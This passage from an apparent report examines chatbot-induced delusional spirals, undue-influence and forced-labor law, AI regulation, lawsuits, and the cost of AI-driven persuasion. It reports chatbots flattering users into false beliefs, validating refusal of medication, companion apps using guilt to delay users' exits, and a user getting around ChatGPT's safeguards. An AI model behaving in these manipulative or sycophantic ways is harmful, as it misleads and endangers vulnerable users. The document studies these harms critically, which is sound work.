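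Brooks does not fit this picture well. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that persists despite contrary evidence, and he gave his up within an hour of getting a straight answer. He seems more like someone misled by a trusted adviser about a subject he could not judge for himself than someone with a psychotic illness. In the persuasion experiments, too, beliefs that an AI had planted were easy to correct. The same kind of chatbot conversation therefore probably worsens illness in people who are already unwell or about to be, and misleads some people who are not. The hospital records are better evidence for the first effect, and nobody has a good estimate of how common the second is. A planned study by the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and Stanford will compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, which could at least show whether the symptoms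 or the long conversations came first (UCSF, *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*).

### How people recovered

Most of the well-documented spirals ended when something outside the conversation contradicted it. James read a newspaper article about Brooks and recognized himself within a few paragraphs. Joe Alary, of Toronto, spent five months and more than $25,000 on an AI companion that was supposedly leading him to a unified theory of physics. A hospital prescribed mood stabilizers, but he refused them after the chatbot validated his doubts. He stopped only when programmers he had hired told him his files contained meaningless code. Tom Millar, a former correctional officer with post-traumatic stress, applied to become pope and realized his theories were nonsense only after his wife left him. Lopez found that people most often came to their senses when a chatbot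 told them something too obviously false.

Recovery could be quick and nearly complete. Seven months after leaving the hospital, Østergaard's patient had no symptoms and was working full time. Losing the belief was itself a shock for Brooks, who had suicidal thoughts, felt deeply ashamed and went into therapy. He sued OpenAI, and by the end of 2025 he had left his job to work for the Human Line, which runs a support group for people coming out of spirals and for their families. Some of the prisoners Lifton studied had likewise turned to lecturing on thought reform.

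The Human Line's online group has about 200 members, who talk in text channels and weekly calls. James values it because people there disagree with him and take time to answer, which ChatGPT never did. Former users and relatives do not always get along. The marriage of a man who goes by Dex ended after his wife began communicating with spirits through ChatGPT. He said that relatives find it hardest to listen to people who have just come out of a spiral and still speak reverently of their chatbot. One of Moore's participants wrote to a chatbot that it might have lied without knowing it, and that a true friend would not leave after one fight.

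No one has tested whether such groups speed recovery, and their members are not typical. When Étienne Brisson, who co-founded the Human Line, first asked for stories on Reddit, six of the ten people who replied described a death or a hospitalization. People who had a brief, strange experience with a chatbot and easily moved on had little reason to reply. Those who still believe what a chatbot told them are represented only when a relative joins because of them, as one woman did because her mother had grown close to an AI.

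## Legal tests for influence without physical force

Allan Brooks, who later sued OpenAI, could have closed ChatGPT at any point in his three-week spiral. Courts normally hold adults to their choices, including foolish ones, as long as nobody forced or deceived them. But they have long made exceptions for some kinds of influence without force, beginning with wills and gifts.

### Wills and gifts

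Undue influence is a legal ground for invalidating a person's consent because someone else's pressure overrode their judgment. Ordinary persuasion does not count, so a daughter may tell her father every week that she needs the house more than her brother does. In Rice v. Clark (2002), quoted in *50 State Undue Influence Project*, the California Supreme Court required pressure amounting "in effect to coercion destroying the testator's free agency".

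This pressure usually happens in private, and the best witness, the person who made the will, is dead by the time anyone contests it. Courts therefore sometimes presume that the pressure occurred. In California, the challenger must first show that the beneficiary had a relationship of trust with the dead person, helped to get the will made and benefited unduly from it. The beneficiary must then prove that the will was freely made. If a widow's bookkeeper finds her a lawyer, sits in on the meeting and inherits most of what her children expected to inherit, the children do not have to prove what the bookkeeper said to her.

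The English case Allcard v. Skinner (1887) applied a similar presumption to a religious community. Mary Allcard joined an Anglican sisterhood, took a vow of poverty and gave the mother superior about £7,000. The sisterhood's rules forbade members to seek outside advice without permission. The judges presumed undue influence because Allcard had given the money under those rules without independent advice, although they did not think the superior had deceived her or wanted the money for herself. Allcard still lost because she had waited about six years after leaving to ask for the money back.

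FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code* reproduces a modern definition, written for cases of elder abuse and also used for wills. Undue influence is "excessive persuasion" that overcomes a person's free will and results in inequity. Courts must consider four factors:

- the victim's vulnerability, such as illness, isolation or distress, and whether the influencer knew or should have known of it
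- the influencer's apparent authority, for example as a relative, spiritual adviser or expert
- the tactics, which may include affection, haste, secrecy, and control over sleep, information or contact with others
- the fairness of the result, including what the victim lost and how far the decision departed from earlier intentions

An unfair result alone is not enough. Several of the tactics resemble those used in Vincent's cell and at Camp K, but a judge can establish that most of them were used without measuring what the victim believed.

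### A lie at a bus stop

In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988), the Supreme Court of California applied these ideas to the Unification Church. David Molko, a 27-year-old law graduate, was waiting for a bus in San Francisco in January 1979 when two members invited him to dinner. He asked whether they had a religious connection, and they said no. That night they took him to a camp in Boonville. He didn't learn that the church ran it until the twelfth day, when a member explained that they had concealed this because people who had heard bad stories about the church tended not to listen. He stayed, gave the church $6,000 and took the California bar exam. Deprogrammers hired by his parents seized him as he left the last session of the exam.

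Tracy Leal, a 19-year-old student, repeatedly asked her hosts whether they were Moonies. They told her the truth after 22 days. She later sold flowers from 7 a.m. to midnight on 19 of 20 consecutive days, until deprogrammers seized her too.

The church conceded, for the sake of argument, that its members had lied, but pointed out that both recruits knew the truth before they formally joined. Molko and Leal replied that by then coercive persuasion had left them unable to refuse. Margaret Singer, who had examined them, agreed. The court ruled that a jury could hear the claims for fraud and emotional distress, as well as Molko's claim that the church had obtained the $6,000 by undue influence. It distinguished a novice who knowingly enters a monastery from someone who undergoes the same pressure unknowingly.

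Leal's claim of false imprisonment failed. She said she had stayed because she feared her family would be damned, but the court held that threats of divine punishment are protected religious speech.

The judges did not decide whether the church had brainwashed anyone, because experts disagreed and that left a question for a jury. They also cited Lifton and Schein as authorities who found brainwashing "remarkably effective", although hardly any of the prisoners in either man's research stayed converted. Both plaintiffs had gone through deprogramming, which may have influenced their accounts. The lies are a much stronger basis for a lawsuit, since a jury can decide what someone said at a bus stop without needing a theory of free will.

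### Expert testimony on brainwashing

Two years later, in *United States v. Fishman* (1990), a federal judge in the Northern District of California refused to let Singer testify about thought reform. Prosecutors had charged Steven Fishman with eleven counts of mail fraud for obtaining money from shareholder lawsuits. He pleaded insanity and partly blamed the Church of Scientology. Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe were to testify about the church's methods of influence.

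The judge had to decide whether their theory was generally accepted among scientists, which was then the test for expert evidence. He compared a beggar, who gets money from some people, with a mugger holding a knife, who gets it from nearly everyone. Scientists agreed that the mugger overcomes a person's will, but they did not agree that persuasion without physical force could do so, or on how to measure it. The judge barred Ofshe from testifying but let Singer describe Fishman's mental state, as long as she did not base her opinion on thought reform.

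The judge gave considerable weight to how the American Psychological Association (APA) had responded to a report by its task force on Deceptive and Indirect Methods of Persuasion and Control (DIMPAC), which it had appointed Singer to lead. In a memo of May 11, 1987, an APA board declined to accept the report because it lacked "scientific rigor" and an evenhanded approach (American Psychological Association, 1987).

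The APA board rejected a report, and this memo added that the board did not have enough information to take a position on the issue. People on one side of the dispute have read more into the memo than that. According to a statement quoted in *Mind Control in New Religious Movements*, the APA declared theories of mental manipulation in new religions unscientific. The Fishman decision similarly shows that the theory had not won general acceptance by 1990, not that it is false.

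### From physical force to "serious harm"

Criminal courts are more cautious, because a conviction can send someone to prison. The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Kozminski* (1988). Two men in their sixties with intellectual disabilities worked on a Michigan dairy farm seven days a week, often for 17 hours a day, and eventually for no pay. The family that ran the farm gave them poor food and housing, told them not to talk to others, and falsely told their relatives that the men did not want to see them. Prosecutors called the men "psychological hostages" whom the family had brainwashed, and a jury convicted the family of holding them in involuntary servitude.

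The Supreme Court overturned the convictions. It held that involuntary servitude required the use or threat of physical force or legal coercion, such as threatening to have someone institutionalized. The government had wanted to include any means that made the victim feel they had no choice. Its lawyer conceded that this could cover a parent who got an adult child to work in the family business by threatening to withdraw affection. The justices also objected that guilt would depend entirely on the victim's state of mind, so nobody could know in advance what was illegal. They allowed a new trial because there was evidence of physical abuse and legal threats.

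Justice William Brennan agreed that the jury had received the wrong instructions but thought the new rule was too narrow. He argued that blackmail, isolation and lack of sleep can subdue people as effectively as a beating, and that these methods would not keep appearing in such cases if they did not work.

Congress moved toward Brennan's view in 2000 by creating a forced-labor offense that covers threats of "serious harm". In 2008 it added a definition of that term, now in the U.S. Code (2024), that includes psychological, financial and reputational harm. Under this definition, as under the law that Raniere's jurors applied, the harm must be serious enough to make a reasonable person in the victim's position comply. The Fifth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, calls this an objective test.

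That answers part of the objection in Kozminski, because guilt no longer depends entirely on the victim's state of mind. The blackmail material in NXIVM's secret society easily fits the definition. The definition is harder to apply when a person would lose friends, a job and a spiritual home all at once.

### OneTaste

OneTaste was such a case. Nicole Daedone co-founded the company in San Francisco in 2004 to teach "orgasmic meditation", a 15-minute practice of stroking a woman's genitals. About 35,000 people took its courses, according to Parlato's *OneTaste Case Raises Questions Over Forced-Labor Conspiracy Charge*. In June 2025 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted Daedone and Rachel Cherwitz, the head of sales, of conspiracy to commit forced labor.

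In *Onetaste Founder Nicole Daedone Sentenced to Nine Years in Prison*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York describes how the two defendants encouraged women to borrow for expensive courses, watched them constantly in communal homes, deprived them of sleep and collected details of their past traumas. The women then worked long hours for little or no pay, and some performed sex acts with investors and clients. Witnesses described threats of dismissal, demotion, ostracism, and financial and spiritual ruin.

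The defense lawyer told the jury that the women had chosen all this and simply left when they stopped liking the organization (Fortune, 2025). National Law Review's *When Persuasion Becomes a Crime* (2026), which argues the defense's side, says that none of the nine women who testified reported being physically stopped from leaving. One of them said she had been both happy and brainwashed, because "the happiness is part of the brainwashing". If jurors accept that reasoning, a woman's statement that she enjoyed herself cannot count as evidence against the charge.

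But debts and threats of dismissal are facts outside the victim's mind, and the trial judge called the evidence abundant when she refused to acquit the two women (Salvatore, 2025, *OneTaste Execs Lose Acquittal Bid In Forced Labor Case*). Threats of spiritual ruin are more doubtful evidence, since the California court would not let Leal sue over similar threats. The verdict also establishes less than either side suggests, because the charge was conspiracy. Conspiracy requires an agreement to obtain forced labor, so the jury did not have to find that the plan had worked on anyone.

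In March 2026 the judge sentenced Daedone to nine years and Cherwitz to six and a half, and awarded seven victims a total of $887,877.64. Both women were in prison in September 2026. They have appealed to the Second Circuit on grounds that include free speech and vagueness. In *United States v. Toure* (2020), the Fifth Circuit rejected a claim that "serious harm" is too vague, but those defendants had to show that existing authority supported them, which is much harder than winning a new argument.

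### Italy, France and Japan

Italy's penal code of 1930 made domination itself a crime. It punished *plagio*, reducing a person to "total subjection", with up to 15 years in prison. In 1968 a court convicted Aldo Braibanti, a gay writer and former partisan, of subjugating two young men. One of the men denied that he had been subjugated. His family had taken him away and put him in a psychiatric hospital, where doctors gave him electric shocks. The Constitutional Court abolished the offense in 1981 because nobody could define or verify total subjection precisely enough for a criminal law.

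French law still criminalizes psychological subjection, but only when it is tied to serious harm. A 2001 law made it a crime to exploit someone's subjection, produced by serious or repeated pressure or by techniques that impair judgment, to lead them into a seriously harmful act. A May 2024 law also punishes creating or maintaining that state if it badly damages the person's health or leads to such an act. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, or five if the offender works online. Even with the harm requirement, prosecutors need a way to recognize subjection.

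Japan mostly regulates how organizations ask for money. A law that took effect in January 2023, after the murder of former prime minister Shinzo Abe, bars organizations from seeking donations by exploiting fears of spiritual harm, refusing to let people leave, or telling people to take out loans or sell their homes. Donors can cancel gifts obtained by the banned methods. In July 2024, Japan's Supreme Court voided an elderly Unification Church member's promise never to ask for her money back. The church had a notary certify the promise and filmed her confirming it, about six months before doctors diagnosed her with Alzheimer's disease.

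In March 2025 a Tokyo court ordered the church's dissolution after finding that its fundraising had cost more than 1,500 people about 20 billion yen. An appeals court upheld the order in March 2026. Dissolution takes away a religious corporation's legal status and assets, but its members may still worship. Introvigne argues that vague ideas of "spiritual abuse" also influenced the rulings, and reports that two United Nations documents condemned Japan's measures as violations of religious freedom.

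### The religious-freedom objection

Many religions ask members to work without pay, obey a superior and give up their property. If a court could call this coercion whenever a former member regretted it, any monastery could be accused of it. The European Court of Human Rights said in 2010 that there is no generally accepted scientific definition of mind control. Religion Watch's *Brainwashing's second act still targeting religion* (2026) describes Argentine prosecutors who treated volunteer work in churches as forced labor, and quotes Introvigne's charge that they took members' denials as evidence of manipulation. The young man's denials in the Braibanti case had been treated the same way. Anderson, the dissenting judge in Molko, thought in *Leal v. Holy Spirit Ass'n for Unification of World Christianity* that the supposed manipulation was simply religious persuasion.

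The majority in Molko replied that the church could still worship, preach and recruit under its own name, and that holding it liable for lies closed only "one questionable avenue" to new members. The same reasoning applies to blackmail, debt and confiscated passports, which secular employers may not use either. It works less well when the main evidence is that someone believed intensely and later stopped. Proposals in Britain and Australia to extend coercive-control offenses to religious groups would make such cases more common. According to Introvigne, the judge in Samrai v. Kalia (2024), an English case against the priest of a Hindu temple in Coventry, found the expert evidence of spiritual abuse flawed and held that distress alone was not legal harm.

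### Rules for manipulative machines

The European Union has applied a ban on manipulative AI since February 2025. Article 5 of its AI Act covers systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques, if four further conditions hold:

1. The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behavior.
2. It does so by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision.
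3. The person takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI covers systems that have the effect of distorting people's behavior, so regulators don't have to prove that a company meant to do this. According to the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the ban can cover a system that picked up manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it, even though the word "purposefully" in the ban seems to require intent. Training on users' ratings could produce such a system.

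The harm threshold excludes much of what the persuasion experiments measured. Suppose a chatbot uses misleading claims to move a million users toward stricter views on immigration. Those users may vote differently, but it would be hard to show that any of them suffered significant harm. A chatbot that talked one user out of necessary medical treatment would be a much clearer violation.

American states have begun with narrower rules for companion chatbots. Since November 2025, New York has required operators to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human, and to refer users who show signs of suicidal thinking to crisis services. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar crisis protocol. Operators must tell users that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. For users they know are minors, operators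 must also give a reminder every three hours to take a break, and take measures to keep sexually explicit images from them. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Legislators removed an early draft's restriction on unpredictable rewards that keep people using the product.

These reminders tell users that they are talking to a machine, but many people in delusional spirals already knew that. Brooks did, and the spiralists were excited because they thought a machine had become conscious. A break might help more, since a user could spend it talking to someone who disagrees. But California guarantees these reminders only to minors, so the guarantee would not have covered Brooks, who was 47.

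### The lawsuits

Families who sue chatbot companies rarely rely on undue influence. They mostly use product liability, negligence and consumer-protection law. Under product liability, a company may have to pay for injuries from a defective design or a missing warning.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that offers conversations with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months in an emotional and sexualized relationship with one of its characters. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to hold at that stage that the output was speech, and let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The California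 court drew a similar line between the Unification Church's conduct and its beliefs. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no jury decided whether the app had caused her son's death.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who had died that April at 16, sued OpenAI for wrongful death. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI replied that he had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had repeatedly directed him to get help, and that he had got around its safeguards. Seven more suits followed in November, including the one by Brooks. They accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too quickly and designing it to be emotionally engaging and sycophantic. To win, each plaintiff has to show that the design was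 a substantial cause of the harm, and researchers have had great difficulty separating the effects of chatbots from those of existing illness.

### The California factors applied to Brooks

Brooks's experience shows how well the older idea of undue influence fits a chatbot.

| Factor | Evidence for undue influence | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | He could not check the mathematics, and he had confided in ChatGPT about the end of his marriage. | He had no history of mental illness, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI was following the conversation. |
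| Apparent authority | ChatGPT judged his theory as an expert would and compared him to Leonardo. | It was not his doctor, lawyer or relative. |
| Tactics | It praised him constantly and told him that the world's encryption was at risk. | It could not control his sleep or whom he spoke to, and he consulted his friends, his brother and Gemini. |
| Unfair result | He lost weeks of his life and had suicidal thoughts afterwards. | He did not hand over property to OpenAI. |

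Of the elements of the legal test, authority fits Brooks's case best. Whether the vulnerability element is met depends on whose knowledge counts. ChatGPT had received all of Brooks's messages, and Adler later showed that OpenAI's own tools could detect the pattern in them, so a court might find that the company should have known Brooks was vulnerable.

Brooks's case fits the result requirement worst, because courts normally remedy undue influence by undoing a transaction, and he made no gift that could be returned. Motive is also a problem. California's Civil Code, which the court applied to Molko's $6,000, defines undue influence as using someone's confidence "for the purpose of obtaining an unfair advantage". Allcard's mother superior wanted nothing for herself, but she accepted the money. Nobody has shown that ChatGPT had such a purpose. OpenAI has a commercial interest in people using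 its product, but it gained nothing from Brooks's belief in chronoarithmics in particular. The elder-abuse definition doesn't mention purpose, which would help him, but it still requires an inequitable result.

The factors would fit a different case much better. Suppose a companion app tells a lonely widower that it will miss him unless he buys a more expensive plan, and he spends his savings on it. The company knows he is lonely, its app uses affection to persuade him, and the company keeps the money.

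Product liability law fits Brooks's case better because he has to prove only that a defective design injured him, not that there was a motive. It would be of little use to someone whose values a chatbot had changed without making them ill or poor.

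## How much human labor indoctrination took

Charles Vincent's jailers put him in a cell with eight men who spent months trying to reform him. ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics without anyone at OpenAI working to convince him. If thought reform was rare because it took so much human attention, chatbots could make something like it common.

### Hours in a group cell

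No one recorded how long cellmates spent on a prisoner, so any figure is a rough estimate. Suppose a prisoner in Peking had five cellmates who could work on him during all 16 waking hours of every day for a year. That comes to 5 × 16 × 365, or 29,200 person-hours, which is more than 14 years of full-time work.

Other assumptions give very different results. Counting the time of Vincent's eight cellmates over three and a half years gives about 160,000 hours, but that includes time they spent eating, studying and criticizing each other. If six prisoners spent ten hours a day on reform and shared the time equally, each would have received about 3,000 hours of attention a year from the other five combined.

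The prisons put in a lot of effort for few converts. If each of Lifton's twenty-five Westerners had received 29,200 hours, the total would be 730,000 hours for the one man he considered truly converted. The Unification Church needed far fewer hours per convert. If one member stayed with each guest for 17 hours a day over a weekend, that would be 34 hours per guest. Fewer than 4 percent of Barker's workshop guests were members two years later, so each lasting recruit would have taken at least 850 hours, plus whatever time members spent on recruits after the weekend. The church could let most guests leave because it only needed to find the few who already wanted something like what it offered, while the prisons had to work on whomever the police had arrested.

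The cellmates' work in the prisons was also unpaid, and they were reforming themselves as they reformed others. The students at Hu's revolutionary university likewise did much of the work of reforming one another. Officials called cadres still had to direct this unpaid work, and Schein thought the results of thought reform varied across China partly because some cadres were more skilled than others.

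### Agitators and secret police

Mass campaigns used much less labor per person. The Chinese Communists claimed they could get 15 percent of the population to work on the other 85 percent, which would give each agitator about six people to persuade. If every agitator spent two hours a day on this for a month, each target would receive about eleven hours of work. The Party had reason to exaggerate the 15 percent, so the real share may have been lower.

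East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had a large staff for a different purpose. Jedlitschka (2012), in *The Lives of Others*, counts 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informers in 1989, in a population of 16.4 million. The Stasi had one employee for every 180 citizens, while the Soviet KGB had one for every 595. Counting informers, the Stasi had one person for every 59 citizens. According to DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008), the informers' main motive was political conviction, so the Stasi depended on people who already believed in the system.

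If each worked 2,000 hours a year, the Stasi's full-time staff had about eleven hours a year for each East German citizen, and fewer if bodyguards, passport inspectors and foreign spies are excluded. The staff concentrated on far fewer people than the whole population, and some files ran to more than a hundred volumes. According to the BStU, the agency that took over its files, the Stasi opened mail, eavesdropped on the regime's critics and secretly broke into their apartments.

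Jedlitschka thinks the Stasi's power rested on the myth that it was everywhere, which kept most people obedient. Kelman would have called this compliance, and it did not last. In the autumn of 1989 hundreds of thousands of people protested in the streets, and by January the government had to dissolve the Stasi. This is weak evidence about persuasion, because the Stasi mostly tried to frighten people. But it shows that a state could watch its citizens more closely than almost any other state and still not win them over.

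### The price of 20,600 messages

Moore and colleagues studied the logs of 19 harmed chatbot users, which averaged about 20,600 messages per user, counting both sides of the conversation. The median was 12,062, and one log with 121,415 messages raised the average.

AI companies charge software developers by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. Suppose the chatbot wrote half of the 20,600 messages, at 300 words (400 tokens) each, and the user's messages averaged 100 tokens. Suppose also that the earlier conversation, which the model rereads before each reply, averaged 20,000 tokens. Developers get a large discount on this reread text. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) gives the prices for GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's model for everyday work.

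| Text | Tokens | Price per million tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's replies | 4.1 million | $10 | $41 |
| New messages for the model to read | 5.2 million | $2 | $10 |
| Earlier conversation that it rereads | 206 million | $0.10 | $21 |
| Total | | | $72 |

The stronger GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much, or about $290. Without the rereading discount, Sol would cost about $460. A cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, costs $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*), so the total would be about $23 even without a discount.

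At $10 an hour, 29,200 hours of human work would cost $292,000, about 4,000 times as much as the conversations with Sol. That comparison overstates the AI's cost advantage, because the cellmates did much more than talk. A fairer comparison is with paying a person to write the same replies. At 36 words a minute, the speed of the elite debaters in the persuasion experiments, typing 3.1 million words would take about 1,430 hours and cost $14,300, or 200 times as much as Sol.

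The gap is growing as AI gets cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. The rate is 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new and 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates the overall decline at five- to tenfold a year. After a year, the $72 would fall to about $5.50 at the 13-fold rate or about $14 at the fivefold rate.

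These estimates come from tests in areas like mathematics, science and chess, and nobody has tracked the price of a given amount of persuasion. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that AI companies are losing money, so investors may be subsidizing part of the fall in price. The difference hardly matters for one target, since a government that wanted to change a particular dissident's mind would pay $72 as readily as $5.50. For ten million people, the total would be $720 million at the higher price and $55 million at the lower.

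AI does not reduce the time indoctrination requires of the target. Reading 3.1 million words at 240 words a minute takes about 215 hours, and the target has to be willing to read for that long.

### The bottleneck argument

Lemov's idea of hyper-persuasion is most worrying if a shortage of human labor limited earlier programs. The cellmates in Peking, the hosts at Camp K and the man in Britain who wrote to Alex all spent many hours on one person and adapted what they said to that person's replies. Few people could do this well. Schein describes how the Chinese Communists developed this skill during years of guerrilla war, when scattered units depended on peasants for food and even ordinary soldiers had to explain the ideology. After 1949 the Party used this experience to indoctrinate the country.

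Persuaders could also become unreliable. Cadres who worked far from headquarters drifted from the official line, so in the 1940s the Party put its own members through thought reform and threatened to expel anyone who refused. Other persuaders changed sides, as Steven Hassan did after recruiting for the Unification Church.

A program therefore had to choose between working intensively on a few people and lightly on many. Giving a million people 29,200 hours each would take 14.6 million full-time workers for a year. Having a model send them 20,600 messages each would cost $72 million. Developers can run as many copies of a model as they can pay for, and no copy will get tired, or quit and publicly explain why. A commercial model may refuse to spread falsehoods, but whoever controls a model can train it to comply. In short text conversations, AI already persuades better than expert humans. So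 a state or a company could, for the first time, give everyone the kind of attention that prisons gave to a few dozen foreigners. Even if that changed only one person in 1,000, it would convert 1,000 people in a population of a million.

### Why cheap attention might not be enough

Print and radio made messages cheaper to deliver long before chatbots did, and neither converted a whole population. A defender of the bottleneck argument can fairly answer that a radio cannot reply to its listeners. The Chinese Communists apparently saw this limit. They controlled newspapers, films, loudspeakers, comics and even village storytellers, yet they still organized study groups in every village so that members could work out how a lesson applied to their own lives. But the measured advantage of conversation is modest. Talking with a model was about 50% more persuasive than reading a short message from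 it, and in the one long follow-up most of the effect had worn off within months.

The high failure rate is a bigger problem for the argument. If attention was what was missing, people who got plenty of it should usually have changed, but nine in ten of Barker's guests did not join, and almost all of Lifton's prisoners eventually rejected what they had learned. The best answer is that failures matter less when each attempt is cheap, just as junk mail can be profitable even though nearly everyone throws it away. That answer holds, but only for converting small minorities, not whole populations. It also assumes that some people would still convert with no group around them. The success rate could be much lower than one in 1,000, and at one in a million even $72 per attempt would be a poor investment.

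Human persuaders also persuaded themselves, an effect that would be lost if an AI did all the talking. When a member of a Chinese study group raised a doubt, everyone else had to argue for the official view, and so practiced defending it. Some of the 29,200 hours therefore went into reforming the five cellmates, and the 15 percent who did the agitating may have changed more than the 85 percent who listened.

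But arguing for a view does not always commit people to it. Vincent helped to reform other prisoners and still turned against Communism, and Kelman's pupils changed their opinions less when they wrote under pressure. A chatbot can also get its users to argue for a view, as the spiralists' Reddit posts show. Writing such posts probably commits people less than months of arguing face to face, but no study has compared the two.

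People may also discount attention that requires no sacrifice. Galanti enjoyed compliments at Camp K from people who had given up their weekend to be there, and according to Schein, prisoners responded to their cellmates' sincerity. A chatbot that praises everyone offers no such sign of sincerity, and users may learn to ignore its praise as they ignore advertising.

The users whom Moore and colleagues studied had not learned to discount a machine's attention. All 19 treated the chatbot as a person at some point, and all expressed affection for it. But all 19 had come to harm, so they show only that some users respond this way. People seem not to discount facts from an AI, since its arguments against conspiracy theories worked about equally well when people thought a human expert was making them. They may still discount its affection and praise. ChatGPT gave Brooks unlimited praise, but it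 still bothered him that not even junior researchers wrote back.

### How to test it

An experiment could vary the amount of attention directly by randomly assigning people to have one, ten or fifty conversations with the same model about the same subject, then measuring their views and values several months after the last one. If fifty conversations changed people little more than ten did, a shortage of labor was probably not what limited persuasion by conversation. If the effect kept growing with more conversations and lasted, the argument that labor was the bottleneck would be much stronger.

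The same experiment could address the other two doubts. To measure how much people discount arguments because they come from a machine, the researchers could lead some participants to believe that a person was writing to them. They would have to justify this deception and reveal it afterwards. Other participants would have to argue for the model's position in front of another person, which would show how much arguing for a position commits people to it.

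The AI would be a minor expense compared with participants' pay. If 20,000 people each had fifty conversations of seven exchanges, GPT-6.2 Sol would cost about $36,000. Paying the participants $10 an hour, at nine minutes a conversation, would cost $1.5 million.

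## Which techniques AI could take over and which need physical power

Charles Vincent's jailers argued with him for years, but they also chained him, kept him awake and decided when he could go home. AI could easily have supplied the arguments, but it could not have kept him in the cell. Lists of techniques such as Biderman's chart do not separate those that work through words from those that need guards, which is the most important distinction for AI.

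### Persuasion in everyday chats

Chatbots use persuasive techniques even when nobody has asked them to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated conversations in which users asked five models about subjects such as politics, marketing and mental health. All but three of the models' 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63 percent of popular Reddit comments on the same questions.

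This is less alarming than it sounds, because giving a reason counts as a technique. Appeals to logic appeared in 69 percent of the models' replies, and a chatbot that never gave reasons would be a poor adviser. Threats appeared only in the human comments. Poungpeth and colleagues also point out that the presence of a technique does not show that a message persuades anyone. The results on mental health are more worrying. Encouragement appeared in 53 percent of those replies, compared with 20 percent overall. It may be what a distressed person needs, but it can also reinforce a harmful belief.

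Some companion apps pressure users who try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user on six popular apps, chat briefly and then say goodbye. On five of the apps, 37.4 percent of the 1,000 replies used an emotional tactic to delay the exit. Some made the user feel guilty, some hinted at something the user would miss, and some role-played grabbing the user's arm. The rate ranged from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, never used these tactics, so companies can evidently build a companion app without them.

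De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 people who had chatted with a companion for 15 minutes. People stayed for an average of 16 seconds after a neutral goodbye and 98 seconds when the companion hinted that it had one more thing to say. They seemed to stay out of curiosity, and enjoyment explained none of the effect. The pushier tactics got angry replies. In a sample of those who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving.

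Even the most effective tactic therefore gained less than a minute and a half. In another experiment, people who read a needy or coercive goodbye said they were more likely to quit the app, but the hint did not have this effect. Members of the Unification Church at Barrytown could delay a guest by failing to call a taxi, whereas an app user can leave by putting down the phone.

### Confessions and vocabulary

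Vincent's captors spent months extracting confessions from him, but chatbot users confess voluntarily. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), about 2,000 British adults talked with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some got a warm version that tried to build a relationship, and others got a cold, formal one. Participants were fairly comfortable sharing personal information with all the versions, at 68 out of 100 on average, and the warm versions raised this only slightly. In the cell, however, a prisoner's cellmates also judged whether his confession was good enough, and his treatment depended on their verdict.

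AI can also change the words a group uses. Lifton thought that stock phrases could settle a question before anyone had discussed it, as when Vincent's cellmates called taking up too much room "imperialistic expansion". *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which members of groups containing both people and AI agents repeatedly described the same abstract shape to random partners and saw how well their descriptions matched. When a third of the members were AI agents, the agents supplied 61 percent of the final vocabulary. People at first resisted wording they thought came from AI, but gradually adopted it. The experiment shows how vocabulary can spread, but few people have strong feelings about the name of a shape, so it doesn't show how convictions spread.

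### Unanimous machines

Schein thought the group cell worked largely because the cellmates agreed with each other. One operator can form a group by running many chatbots. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), 93 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The agents gave the same arguments in every condition. When the agents disagreed with participants, those who talked with three agents moved half a point toward the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who talked with one moved slightly away from it.

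Agreement among AI agents seems to shift people's opinions more on facts than on values. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put 127 people in a group chat with three agents. When all three disagreed with a participant about a factual claim, the participant's opinion shifted quickly, but on questions of value the shifts were smaller and less consistent. Some participants suspected that the agents were coordinating and became more committed to their original view.

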